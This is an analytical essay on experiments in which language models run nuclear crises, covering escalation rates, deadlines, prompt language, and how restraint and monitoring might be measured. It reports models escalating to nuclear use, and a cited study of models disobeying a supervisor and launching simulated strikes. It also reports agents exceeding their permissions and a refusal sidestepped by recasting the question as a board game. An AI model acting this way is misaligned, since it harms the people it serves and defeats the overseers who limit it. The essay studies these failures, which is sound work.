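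The negotiators could agree on much without settling that dispute. Boulanin and colleagues recommend three kinds of control: limits on the weapon itself, control of the place where it operates, and supervision by people who can intervene. The first kind includes restrictions on targets, time and area, ways to deactivate the weapon, and fail-safe mechanisms. Most of these measures either narrow the conditions for firing or stop the weapon, so they do not require the machine to have any judgment. They also apply to weapons however sophisticated they are, which matters because the rules will take at least two years to write.

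Such limits would still let a weapon fire on a target that meets every condition, even when there is a good reason to spare it. Holding fire then requires a person or machine that can recognize the reason and act on it. Among machines, language models have become the obvious candidates because they can process a description of a whole crisis and respond to considerations that no engineer listed.

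## Language models given the choice to escalate or hold back

A language model is a program that learns to write by training on large amounts of text. Researchers can describe a crisis to one, list the options and record its choice. In most such experiments the model leads or advises a country, and the rules let it use nuclear weapons, wait or back down. The experiments therefore test what a model does with a standing permission.

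Results vary widely, even for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in every crisis game that had a deadline, but chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to a set of written scenarios.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let several models run invented countries that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated early. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally used extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

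Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether they were asked to write out a discussion among the players or to give only the team's decision.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

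Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through much longer crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, which they saw only as descriptions in words:

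| Kind of action | Number of options | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | 8 | Symbolic gesture to complete surrender |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | – |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | Announcement that use is "under consideration" to one tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign and ultimatums | 4 | Strike on a homeland base to final warning |
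| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centers |

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. In 95 percent of games a model reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target, and in 76 percent one reached the level of threats against cities. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached threats against cities | Reached strategic nuclear war |
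|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 percent figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne ranked threats against cities above tactical strikes, and apparently counted everything at or above the level of a tactical strike as tactical use. A model that only threatened a city would therefore have been counted. In three cases Payne mentions, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three separate games in which nobody used one later, models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent.

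The share of games with nuclear use also sounds more alarming than the share of moves. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or anything higher in at most 11 percent of its moves. A rate that low can still put a nuclear move in nearly every game. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being nuclear, 96 percent of games would include at least one nuclear choice.

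Three games reached strategic nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. In two of the games, the software raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level, from a final warning in one and from several tactical strikes in the other. To imitate accidents, Payne's rules gave every nuclear-level choice a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder, but never down. The LessWrong post objects that this rule built escalation into the results. The rule does account for all of GPT-5.2's 14 percent in the table.

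No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even a symbolic gesture, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 percent of choices).

Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give way. The game's rules could be a simpler explanation for part of it. Ground generally shifted toward whichever side escalated further, and a game could end with a decisive lead, a surrender, mutual destruction or the last turn, but not with a settlement. A model that offered a concession like Kennedy's over the missiles in Turkey would probably just have lost ground.

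### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Its median peak escalation level rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and giving a final warning. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two of six games, compared with all six without them.

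On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover". It then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In one story, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that escalates after reading this may just be following the prompt. The contest over minerals is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because nobody's survival was at stake and GPT-5.2 still reached the nuclear level in both games. But the winner of that contest took everything, which could also have encouraged a last-minute gamble.

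*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) separately tested the effect of knowing when a game would end. In each round, two models chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Every game stopped after ten rounds at most, but the models knew this in only some of the games. All 80 games in which they knew the limit ended in an attack, compared with 65 percent of the 80 in which they did not.

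Game theory predicts this result. The rules made attacking the better choice in a known last round, whatever the other side did. Each side can therefore expect an attack in round ten, so it has a reason to attack in round nine, and the same reasoning leads back to round one. The models' behavior did not fully match this prediction, since the first attack in games with a known end point came after 1.7 rounds on average. When a game with no known end point led to an attack, the first attack nearly always came in round one. Letting the models exchange messages in games with no known end point reduced the share of games with an attack to 42.5 percent.

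A time limit is a standard way to restrict a weapon, but it also creates a deadline. An authorizer who gives a model a temporary permission should find out how the model behaves just before that permission expires.

### One model, very different results

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), the model had almost no practical reason to hold back. Only its side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and launching won the game at once. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. In a version where the model's side would win even without a launch, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

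Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real nuclear-armed countries in the leading role. The five options ran from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

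GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Reached it in 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Some of the gap comes from comparing rates per answer with rates per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use in the benchmark, at 1.9 percent of answers. If a model chose nuclear use at that rate in each of 31 independent decisions, about 45 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use. A low rate per answer is therefore only partly reassuring, because a crisis can require many decisions.

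The tests also put models in different situations. In Touchent's, models could win immediately at no risk, while in Payne's they faced an opponent that kept escalating. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, with no score and no opponent to respond. A model does not seem to have one fixed level of restraint that all these tests measure.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Only the order of the options changed between runs, so much of the models' restraint was probably random. By contrast, a pilot who fires at one aircraft and spares another has usually seen some difference between them.

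### Officials who declined to launch

During the Cold War, senior American officials also played war games in which they could use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the declassified records and found that the players decided not to launch. They wanted to avoid retaliation, and some also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better.

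The games for language models weakened or removed all three reasons for restraint. Touchent ruled out retaliation. In several of Payne's scenarios, leaders were told that backing down would ruin their reputation. The scoring also favored the higher steps on the escalation ladder, so conventional weapons seldom worked better than nuclear ones. The design of the games may therefore explain as much of the contrast between restrained officials and aggressive models as any difference between the players. A fairer test would give both groups the same nuclear crisis. Lamparth and colleagues gave both groups the same game, but it had no nuclear options.

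Pauly's findings also weaken the objection that models escalate only because a game has no real consequences. The officials faced no real war either, yet they held back. Unlike a model, however, they had colleagues in the room who would remember their choices. People may also behave differently in a real crisis, when they are frightened and responsible for actual lives.

The models' training data is another possible cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials tend to express doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn mostly the threats. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has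 tested it by changing the training texts and rerunning the games.

Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict what a president would do, but the objection matters much less when deciding what authority to give a model, because that decision requires data about models.

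### How the question affects the answer

Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The results therefore don't show this restraint, and may make the models look more aggressive than they would be if asked directly. But a military user who wanted an answer could reword the question in the same way.

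The language of the prompt also affected the launch rate. When a launch was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent in Japanese. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate from 40 percent to 93, though the instruction added no facts about the crisis.

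Changing the country a model advises can have a similar effect. The models in the benchmark chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account.

That defense is harder to make for the informal test in Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of its own side's civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It attacked in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern. Results for one model may therefore not apply to a closely related one,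 let alone to its successor a few months later.

The rules and options that models are given can also affect their choices. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across the benchmark, many of the alternatives that models proposed combined existing options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the strategy game *Age of LLM* (2026), 78 percent of matches went nuclear. Its designers call the failure of deterrence "largely mechanical" because the rules keep launches secret. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game between two nuclear-armed AI players and concluded that the source of AI escalation is not yet known.

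### Measuring restraint

The option to hold back is useful only to the extent that a machine tends to use it, so an authorizer has to measure that tendency before relying on it. Measuring only how often a model holds back is not enough, because holding back at random does not help catch false alarms.

Payne's accident rule gives some evidence of how models handle mistakes. After an accident, the software told the affected model that its escalation had been unintended, and the model could explain this to its opponent. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, but no model told its opponent that the escalation was accidental, and opponents tended to interpret it as deliberate aggression.

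One game between Claude and Gemini went better. It used the first-strike story, which told both sides that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent. Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won. In the same story against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. The prompt permitted both responses, so the outcome depended on which model was making the choice.

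A more useful test would mix true and false warnings in otherwise similar crises and record how often a model fires after each kind. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, changing the order of the options and varying the country. Testers should also vary the deadline and the language, and repeat the whole test whenever the model or its instructions change. However, Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games can expose a model's failures but cannot by themselves show that it is safe to use in a real crisis.

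A model must also recognize the limits of its permission. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to do more than intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes a 2025 study of 12 models, which found that models could disobey a supervisor's commands and launch simulated nuclear strikes. A test that permits every option cannot detect whether a model exceeds its permission, so testers also need scenarios in which some actions are forbidden or the instructions are unclear.

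Limits on allowed actions can block some of these violations without relying on the model's judgment. Another safeguard is a separate monitor. An earlier OpenAI post describes one that checks an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a restriction, and can then pause the session and alert the user. This monitor can pause the session even if the agent would not stop on its own, but it has to detect the violation in time.
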